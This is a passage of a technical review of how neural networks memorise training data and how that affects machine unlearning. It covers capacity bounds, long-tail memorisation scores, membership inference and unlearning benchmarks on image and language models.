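Kajitsuka and Sato (2024) prove in *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers* that a transformer can memorise one label for each of $N$ sequences with about $\sqrt{N}$ parameters, up to logarithmic factors, and that this is the best possible. This is consistent with the experiments, in which storage grows in proportion to the parameter count, because each parameter in the construction needs about $\sqrt{N}$ bits of precision, so the total is still about $N$ bits. No method can use fewer bits, because $N$ inputs have $2^N$ possible yes-or-no labellings and the network needs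 a different setting of its weights for each.

The $\sqrt{N}$ result also requires the inputs to be a minimum distance apart. Without that condition, a network needs at least $(N-1)/2$ parameters, according to an earlier theorem that Kajitsuka and Sato cite. None of these proofs shows that ordinary training would find such weights. The trained networks in the table stored less than 4 bits per parameter, although their weights had 16 or 32 bits each. The theorems therefore set limits on what is possible but are of little use for predicting what a particular classifier has memorised.

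### An example with CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

Random labels for CIFAR-10 take about 166,000 bits to store. CIFAR-100 has the same number of training images but ten times as many classes, so its random labels take $50{,}000 \times \log_2 100 \approx 332{,}000$ bits, exactly twice as many.

At Song and Ye's rate of about 0.78 bits per parameter, a classifier with 60,000 parameters could store about 47,000 bits. That is enough for about 14,000 random CIFAR-10 labels (28% of the total) or about 7,000 random CIFAR-100 labels (14%). Storing every label would take about 210,000 parameters for CIFAR-10 and 420,000 for CIFAR-100.

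The rate comes from transformers, so these numbers are only illustrative for image classifiers. The conclusion also depends on the rate chosen. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the same network could hold 216,000 bits, enough for all of CIFAR-10's random labels and about two thirds of CIFAR-100's. The choice of rate matters less for larger networks. The largest CIFAR-10 network of Zhang and colleagues had about 1.74 million parameters, and even at the lower rate it could hold about four times as many bits as the CIFAR-100 labels require.

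### Why counting label bits does not measure complexity

MNIST has 60,000 training images in ten classes, so its labels take about 199,000 bits to store. This is more than CIFAR-10's labels take, even though MNIST's digits are far easier to classify, because the number of bits depends only on the number of images and classes. A measure of dataset complexity has to subtract the label information that a network can predict.

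*The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) treats learning as a way to send labels in fewer bits. A sender and a receiver both have the images, but only the sender has the labels. The sender transmits the first few labels uncompressed. Both sides then train the same network on the labels sent so far. The sender uses the network's predictions to encode the next batch, and the receiver uses them to decode it. They then retrain and repeat. A label to which the network gives probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits, so one predicted with 99% confidence takes about 0.014 bits and one predicted at 10% takes 3.3. The sender doesn't need to send the weights, because the receiver can reproduce the training.

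This method encoded the MNIST labels in 4,100 bits, or about 0.07 bits per label, and the CIFAR-10 labels in 45,300 bits, or about 0.91 bits per label. Those totals are 2% of the raw count for MNIST and 27% for CIFAR-10. By this measure, CIFAR-10 is eleven times as complex as MNIST, although its raw count is lower. No method can compress truly random labels on average.

These totals are upper limits, since a better network or training method would give a shorter code. They also overstate how much a network must memorise about individual images, because labels sent early take more bits to encode when the network has not yet learned what a cat or a truck looks like. Deleting one photograph should not remove that general knowledge.

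In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) take the total number of bits needed to send the labels this way and subtract the number needed with the final trained network. The difference, called the *prequential regret*, is large when the network ends up fitting labels it could not predict beforehand. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, its correlation with the generalisation gap was at least 0.9. The generalisation gap is roughly the expected forget gap for a random forget set, so the regret should also indicate how much a network has to unlearn. Computing it requires no test data.

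## Which examples are memorised as models grow and datasets get harder

Prequential regret is a single number for a whole dataset, but an unlearning request is for particular examples. How much a network has to unlearn therefore depends on which examples it memorised, and that changes with its size and the rest of the data.

### Why accurate learning can require memorisation

In Feldman's theory, a class like "bird" is a mixture of many *subpopulations*, such as different species seen close up, in foliage or against the sky. A few subpopulations are common and many are rare, a pattern known as a long tail. A training set drawn from such a mixture contains many subpopulations with exactly one example each.

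Suppose one of $n$ training images shows a kingfisher from directly below. Learning its label will help with future images if such views make up about $1/n$ of all images, but not if the photograph is an outlier that will never recur. The learner can't tell which is true from a single example. In a long-tailed distribution, enough of these single examples are useful that the learner does best by fitting all of them, including the outliers.

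The argument assumes that the learner does not know in advance how common each subpopulation is, and that it cannot predict a subpopulation's label well until it has seen at least one member. It also assumes that all members of a subpopulation share a label, and that the learner's prediction for the member it saw tends to carry over to the others. Feldman proves this last assumption for some linear classifiers and argues that it is likely to hold for deep networks.

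In the simplest version, each subpopulation is a single point. Let $k_1$ be the number of points that appear once in the training data and that the trained model still gets wrong. The expected error on new data then satisfies

$$\text{err} \ge \text{opt} + \tau_1 \cdot \mathbb{E}[k_1], \qquad \tau_1 = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}{\mathbb{E}[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]},$$

where opt is the lowest error any algorithm could achieve and $\alpha$ is the frequency of a randomly chosen point. The factor $\tau_1$ is the expected frequency of a point that turned up exactly once, so it is the price of not fitting one such example.

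Feldman works this out for $n = 50{,}000$ examples from 50,000 subpopulations, where the $i$-th most common has a frequency proportional to $1/i$. About 17% of the examples, or 8,500, are then the only one from their subpopulation, and each of these that a learner gets wrong adds about $0.47/n$ to its error. With ten equally common classes, a learner that guesses the labels of these examples gets nine tenths of them wrong. Its error rises by about $8{,}500 \times 0.9 \times 0.47/50{,}000$, or 7 percentage points, above an optimal error of about 15%.

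If few subpopulations have frequencies near $1/n$, a learner that doesn't memorise makes negligibly more errors, so it can be accurate without memorising. The theory therefore ties memorisation to dataset complexity. Feldman points to networks trained with differential privacy, which limits how much any one example can affect the trained model. They reached 98% accuracy on MNIST, against 99.2% without privacy. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, they reached 82.7%, against 92.8%. Accuracy fell far more on the harder dataset, but private training also adds noise, so not all of the loss can be attributed to a lack of memorisation.

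The theory explains mislabelled examples less well. If a wrongly labelled image has many correctly labelled neighbours, the learner can infer the right label, and memorising the wrong one may do harm. Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* that existing accounts conflate valid but unusual examples with noise. Both can have a memorisation score near 1, but retraining without an unusual, correctly labelled image should lower accuracy on similar images, while retraining without a mislabelled one may raise accuracy.

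### How many images a classifier memorises

Measuring memorisation scores directly requires retraining without each example in turn. For 50,000 images and a standard error of 0.1, that takes on the order of $50{,}000/0.1^2$, or five million, training runs. Feldman and Zhang instead train each network on a random 70% of the images, so every run contributes to every image's score, either as a network that trained on the image or as one that did not.

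They trained 4,000 networks each for MNIST and CIFAR-100 and 2,000 for ImageNet. With 4,000 networks, their error bound implies a standard error of at most about 0.035 for each score. The estimates are probably slightly too high for networks trained on all the data, because a 70% subset contains fewer similar images to support an unusual image's label. On CIFAR-100, test accuracy was 72.3% with the subsets and about 76% with the full training set.

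About 32% of ImageNet's training images had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. On CIFAR-100, 18,099 of the 50,000 training images (36%) scored at least 0.25. By contrast, few MNIST digits were highly memorised. Feldman and Zhang attribute this to the dataset's low variety and many examples per class, as the long-tail theory would predict.

Removing the memorised 32% of ImageNet and retraining lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with about 2.6 for a random 32%, so the memorised images contributed modestly more to accuracy than average. A more targeted test on CIFAR-100 gives better evidence that memorised images improve accuracy. Feldman and Zhang found 1,015 pairs in which a memorised training image raised accuracy on one test image by an estimated 15 points or more. Retraining without the training images in those pairs, at most 2% of the data, lowered test accuracy from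 76.1% to 73.5%. Nearly all of this loss came from the 888 test images in the pairs, on which accuracy fell from 72% to 45%.

Some of that benefit is an artefact of data collection. In the pairs with the strongest effects, the two images were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series. But more than 80% of the effects were weaker, and most of those pairs showed separate scenes that looked similar. Even perfect unlearning of such images should lower test accuracy, so a drop does not by itself show that an unlearning method has damaged the model.

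Networks also memorise examples in the layers before the final one. Feldman and Zhang took the internal features of a network trained on all of CIFAR-100 and trained thousands of new final layers on subsets of the images. Only 38 images had memorisation scores above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they trained whole networks. The features already placed the memorised images close to others of their class, so a final layer could classify them without having trained on them. An unlearning method that edits only the final layer would probably leave that information in place.

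### How memorisation changes with depth

Feldman and Zhang found that different architectures memorised largely the same CIFAR-100 images, and that the differences tracked the architectures' accuracy. In *What do larger image classifiers memorise?*, Lukasik, Nagarajan and colleagues (2023) applied the estimator to networks of different sizes within one family, using 400 random subsets for each size. Their main experiment used ResNets, a standard type of image classifier, with 8 to 110 layers. The accuracies below come from training on all of CIFAR-100.

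| Layers | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 66% | 57% | 9 |
| 14 | 82% | 65% | 17 |
| 20 | 90% | 67% | 23 |
| 32 | 98% | 69% | 29 |
| 44 | 100% | 71% | 29 |
| 56 | 100% | 71% | 29 |
| 110 | 100% | 73% | 27 |

The average memorisation score rose up to 20 layers and then fell slightly. Until then, accuracy on images in the training subset grew faster than accuracy on images left out of it. Once accuracy on the training images neared 100%, it could barely rise further, while accuracy on the left-out images kept improving. In the table, the gap between the two accuracies peaks later, at 32 to 56 layers, probably because a shallower network is enough to fit 70% of the data.

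The gap is roughly the expected forget gap for randomly chosen deletions, so on CIFAR-100 the amount to unlearn should triple between 8 and 32 layers and then stop growing. On ImageNet, where Lukasik and colleagues used small networks called MobileNets, the average score kept rising up to the largest size because none of the networks fitted all the training data. Average memorisation increases with network size until the network is large enough to fit its dataset, and a harder dataset requires a larger network to reach that point.

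In deeper networks, more images had memorisation scores near 0 and more had scores near 1, which the average score does not show. Lukasik and colleagues found this on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet and ImageNet, and also when they widened a 32-layer network instead of deepening it. They then sorted the CIFAR-100 images by how their scores changed with depth, treating small changes as no change.

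| Path of the score as depth increases | Ignoring changes under 0.05 | Ignoring changes under 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | 17.5% | 29.8% |
| Falls | 14.5% | 10.5% |
| Rises, then falls | 31.6% | 18.7% |
| Stays about constant | 24.3% | 39.5% |
| Other | 12.1% | 1.6% |

Larger classifiers clearly do not memorise every example more, but these counts do not support the claim in Lukasik and colleagues' abstract that larger models memorise most examples less. With the lower threshold, 46% of the images had scores that fell or that peaked and then fell. With the higher threshold, only 29% did, about as many as had rising scores.

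Images with constant scores tended to be easy and unambiguous, and networks of every size memorised them only slightly. Images with falling or peaking scores were mostly hard but correctly labelled. For one image of a plain, 20-layer networks gave the correct label only 22% of the time and more often predicted "caterpillar", while 110-layer networks were correct 86% of the time. The deeper networks had learned enough from other images to classify this one without memorising it.

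The images whose memorisation scores rose as the networks grew were mostly ambiguous or mislabelled. The 20-layer networks classified one picture as "willow tree", its official label, 74% of the time. The 110-layer networks chose that label only 20% of the time and "forest", which is arguably just as good, 75% of the time. As a network gets better at recognising what is in such a picture, it becomes less likely to predict the official label and has to memorise it instead. Better general learning therefore increases the amount to unlearn for a mislabelled image.

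A small synthetic experiment shows why scores for hard examples can fall. Lukasik and colleagues placed a few outliers from one class inside a ring of the other, then left one outlier out of training. A network with one hidden layer learned separate regions around the remaining outliers and missed the absent one. A larger network with four hidden layers learned one connected region that covered it. Deleting any single outlier would therefore require less unlearning in the larger network, but deleting all of them would require removing the whole region.

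These patterns are easy to miss with measures that take less computation. One common substitute for the memorisation score is the average probability that a network assigns to the correct label during training. It correlates well with the score, but Lukasik and colleagues found that its distribution had a single peak at every depth instead of two. They also found no images for which it fell steadily with depth, as it would if it tracked rising memorisation. Such a substitute may rank examples well enough within one network but give misleading comparisons between small and large networks.

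The training method also affects how much a network memorises. In distillation, a small student network learns to match the outputs of a larger teacher network instead of the labels. A 32-layer network trained in the usual way scored 98% on CIFAR-100's training images and 69% on its test images. With a 110-layer teacher, it scored 95% and 73%, narrowing the gap from 29 points to 22. Of the images that the student memorised less, 97% were ones whose memorisation scores rise with depth, a group that includes many ambiguous and mislabelled pictures. A distilled small network should therefore have less to unlearn than the same network trained on the labels, and a comparison with a large network would partly reflect that difference in training.

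### More classes, more memorisation

Comparing CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100 changes the images as well as the number of classes. In *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?*, Kozal, Wasilewski and colleagues (2025) instead trained an 18-layer ResNet on the first 10, 20, 50 or all 100 classes of CIFAR-100, and each time computed memorisation scores for images from the same first ten classes. The scores rose with the number of classes, most visibly near 1. The trend was very similar on Tiny ImageNet.

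Adding classes also enlarged the training set, from 5,000 images to 50,000. The extra images are unlikely to explain the result, because more data usually reduces memorisation, as it did when Kozal and colleagues trained on different fractions of CIFAR-10. The extra classes apparently increased memorisation more than the extra data reduced it.

Kozal and colleagues suggest that a network of fixed capacity has to learn more general features when it must separate more classes, which leaves a larger number of unusual images to memorise individually. A simpler possible explanation is that an odd picture of an apple has more competing labels among a hundred classes than among ten, so a network that never trained on it is more likely to misclassify it. Repeating the experiment at several network widths would help to distinguish these explanations, since only the first depends on limited capacity.

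With all 100 classes, the average score soon levelled off as the network got wider, but the most memorised images' scores kept rising. The 34- and 50-layer networks had lower scores than the 18-layer one. Both results broadly agree with those of Lukasik and colleagues, although the two deeper networks overfitted, which makes the comparison less reliable.

The same study contains a hint that strongly memorised labels may be easy to lose. Kozal and colleagues trained a network on ten groups of classes, one after another. When they kept only 500 old images for rehearsal, accuracy on memorised images fell sharply after training on two further groups, but it stayed high when all the old data remained available. Fine-tuning for unlearning also continues training without the examples to be forgotten, but it keeps the same classes and nearly all the data, so the network might lose the memorised labels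 much more slowly.

### Overparameterised models and membership inference

Membership inference attacks also exploit differences in confidence, which memorisation scores leave out, and extra parameters tend to make these attacks more successful. *Parameters or Privacy*, by Tan and colleagues, proves that this can happen in linear regression even when the attacker does not know the true label. An overparameterised model reproduces its training labels exactly, so its outputs on training points vary as much as the labels do. Its outputs on new points shrink towards zero as the number of parameters grows, so a large output becomes a sign that the point was in the training data.

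In this setting, the attacker's advantage falls to zero when the model has about twice as many parameters as training points, because its outputs on training points and new points then vary equally. With more parameters, the advantage rises towards 1, which means perfect detection. Ridge regularisation, a penalty on large weights, increases the advantage here because it further shrinks the outputs on new points.

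For classifiers, the effect of model size depends on when training stops. In *A Blessing of Dimensionality in Membership Inference through Regularization*, Tan, LeJeune and colleagues (2022) trained networks of many widths on image classification, shopping records and translation. Their membership inference attack sets a separate loss threshold for each example, which avoids the main weakness of attacks that use one rule for every example. When they stopped training each network at its best validation accuracy, the wider networks were generally more accurate but also more vulnerable to the attack.

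The ranking changed when the researchers matched the networks on either exposure or validation error. Wider networks made fewer errors when training stopped at the same exposure, and had lower exposure when it stopped at the same validation error. Wide networks seem to learn the general structure of the data faster than they memorise individual examples, so stopping early can capture much of the benefit before the memorisation happens. The researchers do not claim that this holds for every task or every kind of regularisation.

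Exposure also kept growing with further training after test error levelled off, because the loss on training examples fell faster than the loss on new ones. Two networks with the same width and test accuracy can therefore differ in how much they have to unlearn. An unlearning experiment that trains networks of every width to zero training error gives the wide ones more time to memorise than they need for accuracy. Its results may not carry over to networks whose training stopped earlier.

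### Language models

Training a large language model hundreds of times on different subsets is too expensive, so researchers have had to estimate memorisation from a single training run. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2024) did this for Pythia, a 2023 family of eight models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Its developers had released copies of each model saved throughout training, along with the exact order of the training texts.

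The method comes from economics, where it is called difference-in-differences. It measures how much a model's predictions improve on a batch of texts from just before it trains on them to some later step, then subtracts the improvement on texts it never trained on over the same period. For texts used at step $g$ and a model saved at step $c$, the estimate is

$$\hat{\tau}_{g,c} = \big(\bar{Y}_c(g) - \bar{Y}_{g-1}(g)\big) - \big(\bar{Y}_c(\infty) - \bar{Y}_{g-1}(\infty)\big),$$

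where $\bar{Y}$ is the average log-probability that the model gives to the texts and $\infty$ marks the unused ones. If the average rises by 30 on the training batch and by 20 on the unused texts, the estimate is 10. The subtraction removes general improvement in the language, on the assumption that both sets of texts would have improved equally without training on the batch.

Memorisation was stronger and lasted longer in the larger models. The smallest had no detectable memorisation beyond the initial training step. In the others, part of the effect faded and the rest levelled off after about 25,000 further steps. By the end of the first pass through the data, many earlier batches had no statistically detectable effect left, while the most recent ones had the strongest. There might therefore be less to remove when a deletion request concerns an early text than when it concerns a late one,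 even in the same model. The estimates are averages over batches, so they cannot identify which individual texts a model memorised, and an unusual early text may still be strongly memorised.

The Pythia models all trained on the same amount of text, so the larger ones had more capacity for each passage. Developers usually give larger models more data. The newer study *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* tested that situation.

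The models in that 2025 study had 10 million to about a billion parameters, and each trained once on an amount of text chosen to suit its size. The attack compared each model with 128 reference models. Its score is the chance that it ranks a random training text above a random unused one, so guessing would score 0.5. The attack scored 0.59 on the smallest model, 0.70 at 85 million parameters, 0.55 at 489 million, 0.65 at 604 million and 0.55 on the largest.

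These scores follow no steady trend with size. That is compatible with the Pythia results and with Morris and colleagues' finding that exposure depends on the ratio of capacity to data, because the training data here grew along with the models. A larger model need not hold more information about each training text if its training data also grows proportionately. The irregular scores may also partly reflect differences between training runs.

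## Experiments that vary how strongly the deleted examples are memorised

If memorisation makes unlearning harder, strongly memorised images should be harder to remove than barely memorised ones, even from the same network. Zhao and colleagues tested this in 2024 with an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, each trained on 45,000 images. For each network, they built three forget sets of 3,000 training images each: those with the lowest memorisation scores, those with scores nearest 0.5 and those with the highest scores. They tuned every unlearning method separately on each forget set to maximise its ToW score.

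The three groups differ widely in how much there is to unlearn. On CIFAR-10, a model retrained without the low group still labelled 99.7% of it correctly, compared with 73.6% for the middle group and 23.4% for the high group. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 99.9%, 52.6% and 2.6%. The original models labelled at least 99.8% of every group correctly, so the forget gap ranged from almost nothing to 97 percentage points.

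| ToW | CIFAR-10 low | middle | high | CIFAR-100 low | middle | high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.23 | 0.98 | 0.52 | 0.03 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| L1-sparse | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| NegGrad+ | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| SCRUB | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| SalUn | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
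| Random relabelling | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.41 |

For the low-memorisation group, no method clearly did better than leaving the model unchanged. As memorisation rose, the four methods listed right after this baseline in the table scored steadily worse on both datasets.

These scores are lower largely because the forget gap was larger to begin with. Fine-tuning closed a larger share of the gap for the high group than for the middle group, about 71% versus 65% on CIFAR-10 and 90% versus 84% on CIFAR-100. NegGrad+ also closed a larger share for the high group on both datasets, while L1-sparse closed a somewhat smaller one. But on CIFAR-10, the 29% that fine-tuning left on the high group was 22 points of accuracy, while the 35% it left on the middle group was 9 points. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that memorisation increases the amount to unlearn, but much weaker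 evidence that each memorised image is harder to unlearn.

The side effects of unlearning also varied between datasets. On CIFAR-100, fine-tuning left test accuracy 2 points below the retrained model's for the low group, 7 points for the middle group and 10 points for the high group. On CIFAR-10, the gap shrank from 5 points for the low group to 1 point for the high group. The trade-off between accuracy and forgetting is easiest to see in CIFAR-100's high group. After SCRUB, the network had 71% test accuracy, close to the retrained model's 74%, but still labelled 41% of the deleted images correctly. The fine-tuned network labelled only 12% of them correctly, but its test accuracy was 63%.

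On CIFAR-10, the two relabelling methods, SalUn and random relabelling, did better on the high-memorisation group than on the low-memorisation group. They push the model towards wrong answers, which helps with images that a retrained model would get wrong but does harm on the others. SalUn reduced accuracy on the low group to 81%, while the retrained model scored 99.7%. A membership inference attack classified 96% of those images as unseen, compared with 1% for the retrained model. On CIFAR-100, both relabelling methods got worse as memorisation rose, as the other methods did, although Zhao and colleagues describe relabelling as a general exception to their finding.

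Comparing predictions one by one makes the methods look less successful. For CIFAR-10's high group, fine-tuning more than tripled the ToW score, but the unlearned model still disagreed with the retrained one on 7.1% of predictions, barely less than the original model's 7.3%. NegGrad+ raised the disagreement to 12.2%.

This design varies the images and holds the network fixed, so it cannot show how network size affects unlearning. Comparing the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 results does not isolate the effect of size either, because the CIFAR-100 network was deeper but was also trained for 150 epochs instead of 30 and on randomly cropped and flipped images. The score for the highly memorised group was higher on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10 for NegGrad+, but lower for SCRUB. Lukasik and colleagues also found that networks of different sizes memorise partly different images, so a test of size would have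 to track the same images across networks of different sizes.

### Overlap between the forget and retain sets

Zhao and colleagues also studied *entanglement*, which is how far the forget and retain sets overlap in the network's internal representation. Unlearning an image might damage the network's answers on retained images that it represents in nearly the same way. Let $\phi_i$ be the list of numbers that represents image $i$ just before the final layer of the original model. Let $\mu_S$, $\mu_R$ and $\mu$ be the averages of these lists over the forget set $S$, the retain set $R$ and all the training data. The entanglement score is

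$$\text{ES} = \frac{\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{i \in R}\lVert\phi_i - \mu_R\rVert^2 + \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{j \in S}\lVert\phi_j - \mu_S\rVert^2}{\frac{1}{2}\left(\lVert\mu_R - \mu\rVert^2 + \lVert\mu_S - \mu\rVert^2\right)}.$$

The numerator measures how spread out each set is, and the denominator measures how far apart their averages are, so the score is higher when the sets are more spread out or their averages are closer together.

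To vary the score, the researchers ranked the training images by distance from the overall average. The 3,000 most distant images formed the low-entanglement forget set, and images further down the ranking formed the medium- and high-entanglement sets. On CIFAR-10, their entanglement scores were about 310, 1,077 and 1,612. Every method did worse on the high set than on the low set, though by very different amounts. SCRUB's ToW fell from 0.94 to 0.92, while random relabelling's fell from 0.77 to 0.44. The proposed explanation is that training the model to mislabel one image also pushes its retained neighbours towards the wrong label. The same decline appeared on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet.

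But the unedited model also scored worse on the more entangled sets. On CIFAR-10, its score fell from 0.94 to 0.76 as the forget gap grew from 5 points to 23. Damage to retained neighbours cannot explain this drop, because no unlearning had been applied. The average memorisation score of the deleted images also rose, from 0.08 in the low-entanglement set to 0.39 in the high-entanglement set, so memorisation probably accounts for some of the apparent effect of entanglement.

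The memorisation experiment has the opposite problem, because its three groups all had high entanglement scores. They ranged from about 14,700 to 32,800 on CIFAR-10, at least nine times the score of the "high" set above. Such high scores are not very surprising, since the score depends on the distance between averages and a random forget set has nearly the same average as the whole dataset. By the formula, a random 3,000 of 45,000 images would typically score above 10,000. Because no group had a low score, the experiment doesn't show whether memorised images are hard to remove when they lie well apart from the rest of the data. However, entanglement is unlikely to have caused the decline across the groups, since the medium-memorisation group was the most entangled and the high-memorisation group the least.

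### Unlearning in stages

Since different methods suit different groups, Zhao and colleagues proposed the Refined-Unlearning Meta-algorithm (RUM), which splits a mixed forget set into groups by memorisation score and unlearns them in sequence. Each group's images count as retained data until its turn comes. The simpler version uses the same method for every group, while the full version chooses a method for each.

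The test used a forget set of 3,000 images, 1,000 from each level of memorisation. As a control, the researchers also split the set into random thirds and unlearned those in sequence, to check that any benefit came from the sorting and not just from working in smaller steps.

| ToW | CIFAR-10 all at once | random thirds | by memorisation | CIFAR-100 all at once | random thirds | by memorisation |
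|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.849 | 0.712 | 0.937 | 0.734 | 0.589 | 0.784 |
| L1-sparse | 0.794 | 0.716 | 0.900 | 0.824 | 0.604 | 0.883 |
| NegGrad+ | 0.802 | 0.632 | 0.879 | 0.861 | 0.613 | 0.921 |
| SalUn | 0.731 | 0.727 | 0.887 | 0.545 | 0.538 | 0.614 |

Sorting by memorisation helped every method, and random thirds were worse than no split at all. The full version scored 0.965 on CIFAR-10 by doing nothing to the low group, fine-tuning for the middle group and using SalUn for the high group. On CIFAR-100 the best choice was NegGrad+ throughout, so the full version scored the same 0.921 as the simpler one. (Zhao, Luca and Triantafillou have since tried RUM on vision transformers.)

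These scores are probably higher than a real user would get. The researchers adjusted the settings at each step until accuracy came close to the retrained model's, and a real user has no retrained model. They also picked the method for each group from their earlier results on the same datasets and networks.

It is not clear why random thirds did so badly. After NegGrad+ on random thirds of the CIFAR-10 set, the network still labelled 99.6% of the deleted images correctly, against 64% for the retrained model. Later steps may restore what earlier ones removed, since each step also trains on retained data. If this were the full explanation, unlearning the highly memorised images first should also fail, because two more rounds of training follow, but reversing the order hardly changed the ToW scores. It did affect the membership results. With SalUn on CIFAR-10, the gap to the retrained model's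 membership score grew from 0.03 to 0.22. For SalUn, working in stages helps partly because later steps repair the excessive forgetting of the low-memorisation group.

RUM would be impractical if it needed true memorisation scores, which take far more computation than retraining. Zhao and Triantafillou (2024), in *Scalability of memorization-based machine unlearning*, compared substitutes that need less computation. Recording the network's confidence in each correct label during training added about 8% of the computation needed for retraining on CIFAR-100. Another substitute, *holdout retraining*, fine-tunes the finished model on test images and measures how much its prediction on each training image changes. This added about 3% and needs no access to the original training run. A third, based on how sharply the loss curves around each image, took more than twice as long as retraining.

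All three substitutes for memorisation scores tested in RUM improved the unlearning methods. With NegGrad+ on CIFAR-100, sorting by confidence raised ToW from 0.82 to 0.89, and sorting by holdout retraining raised it from 0.88 to 0.97. The starting scores differ because a separate forget set was chosen using each substitute. Holdout retraining has a rank correlation of only 0.62 with memorisation on this dataset, so RUM does not seem to need an accurate memorisation ranking. Unlearning in stages took about twice as long as unlearning everything at once, but only about an eighth as long as retraining.

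Zhao and Triantafillou also ran five deletion requests in a row, removing 3,000 images each time and recalculating the scores in between. On CIFAR-10, plain NegGrad+ improved from one request to the next, and RUM's advantage over it narrowed. They attribute this to the early requests removing the most memorised images, which leaves later forget sets more uniform and easier to unlearn. Together, the five requests deleted a third of the training data, far more than most real requests would cover.

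The advice to do nothing for weakly memorised images also holds up on random forget sets, which resemble ordinary requests more than sets picked from the extremes. In *PeriUn*, Yoo, Han and colleagues (2026) compared original and retrained models on random sets of 3,000 images. Retraining mostly changed the answers on images the original model was least confident about, while confident predictions stayed much the same. They therefore applied SalUn only to the least confident part of each forget set. ToW rose from 0.968 to 0.979 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.946 to 0.978 on CIFAR-100. On Tiny ImageNet with a VGG-16 network, the result was 0.22 above the best competing method.

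Skipping images is a privacy risk because the model's losses on them may still reveal that it trained on them. Yoo and colleagues report that their approach also improved the membership inference results, but they used a weaker type of attack that applies the same rule to every image.

### Repeated text and hard text in language models

Researchers can control how strongly a language model memorises a text by changing how often it appears in the training data. Baluta, Lamblin and colleagues (2024) did this in *Unlearning in- vs. out-of-distribution data in LLMs under gradient-based methods*, using a 220-million-parameter model that translates between English and German. They added sets of 512 ordinary sentence pairs to the training data once, 10 times or 100 times, along with sets of random ten-character strings. For comparison, they trained a second model without any of these additions.

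The paper calls a text difficult if the reference model gives it a high loss, which is different from being difficult to unlearn. It defines memorisation as the text's log-probability under the original model minus its log-probability under the reference model. Difficulty correlated only weakly with memorisation for sentences seen once, but strongly for those seen 100 times. The strong correlation partly follows from the definitions. If the original model gives a text a probability near 1, the first log-probability is near zero, so memorisation is close to the reference model's loss, which is the difficulty. After a single exposure, the probability is still far from 1, so a difficult sentence is not necessarily strongly memorised.

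The unlearning results partly contradict the image experiments. Baluta and colleagues raised the loss on the forget set without training on retained data. Removing random strings barely affected translation quality, although one pass over the forget set did not remove them fully. Removing ordinary sentences was quicker but soon made translation worse, because the model also forgot similar sentences elsewhere in the training data. Among ordinary sentences, the more difficult ones had a slightly better trade-off between forgetting and translation quality, although the paper claims the opposite when introducing its experiments.

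A model has to learn random strings almost entirely by memorising them, since nothing else in the data helps to predict them. Removing them took more steps but caused less damage. This fits the theorem in *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning* that memorisation can make forgetting easier, and it does not necessarily conflict with the ToW results. A method may have more to remove when an example is memorised, yet disturb less of what the model also uses for other data.

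Repetition also affects how thoroughly a fact is removed. Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025), in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, trained small language models on 10,000 invented biographies, showing some ten times as often as others. They then made the models unlearn the answers to questions about the biographies, such as where a person worked. In a 20-million-parameter model, accuracy on these questions fell below 20% for both groups. But when the model had to complete the original biographies, its accuracy was about 20 percentage points higher for the biographies shown more often. Frequent facts were also harder to remove at the other model sizes and in OLMo-7B, a model with public training data, which was tested on real facts such as capital cities.

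The forget gap cannot explain this difference, because it is nearly the same for both kinds of biography. The original models could complete both kinds almost perfectly, and a model that never saw an invented biography has little chance of producing its details. Two facts with nearly the same gap can therefore differ in how firmly a model stores them. One of the three unlearning methods trained the model to answer "I don't know". Accuracy on the biographies was still at least 98% in both groups, so this method suppressed the answers to questions without removing the facts.

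Cheng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning*, look for the causes of difficulty inside the model. A *circuit* here is the set of connections between a model's components that matter most for a particular prediction. The researchers first search for examples whose loss stays low after unlearning (hard) and examples whose loss rises (easy), and extract the typical circuit of each kind. A new example's score depends on how similar its own circuit is to these two:

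$$\text{CUD} = \frac{1 - s_E}{(1 - s_E) + (1 - s_H)},$$

where $s_E$ is its similarity to the easy circuit and $s_H$ its similarity to the hard one. An example with similarities of 0.8 and 0.4 scores $0.2/(0.2 + 0.6) = 0.25$, which is on the easy side.

They tested the score on TOFU, a benchmark of invented author profiles, by replacing the standard forget set with either high-scoring or low-scoring examples. Averaged over four unlearning methods, forgetting was 14.1 points worse on the hard set and 3.3 points better on the easy set. Performance on retained data also fell 2.4 points more with the hard set. Easy examples relied more on connections in the early and middle layers, and hard ones on layers close to the output. *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* (2026) reports that the hard examples also have a rougher loss landscape, with more and higher barriers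 between models.

The score helps predict which examples will be hard to unlearn, but it does not test whether memorisation is the reason. Cheng and colleagues treat a low loss after unlearning as a sign of strong memorisation. The loss can also stay low because the model can predict the text from other texts, and a model retrained without that text would then have a low loss on it too. Examples similar to ones that were hard to unlearn can be expected to be hard to unlearn themselves, so the more informative result is that the score also predicted difficulty for methods that were not used to choose the reference examples.

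### Deleted images that return

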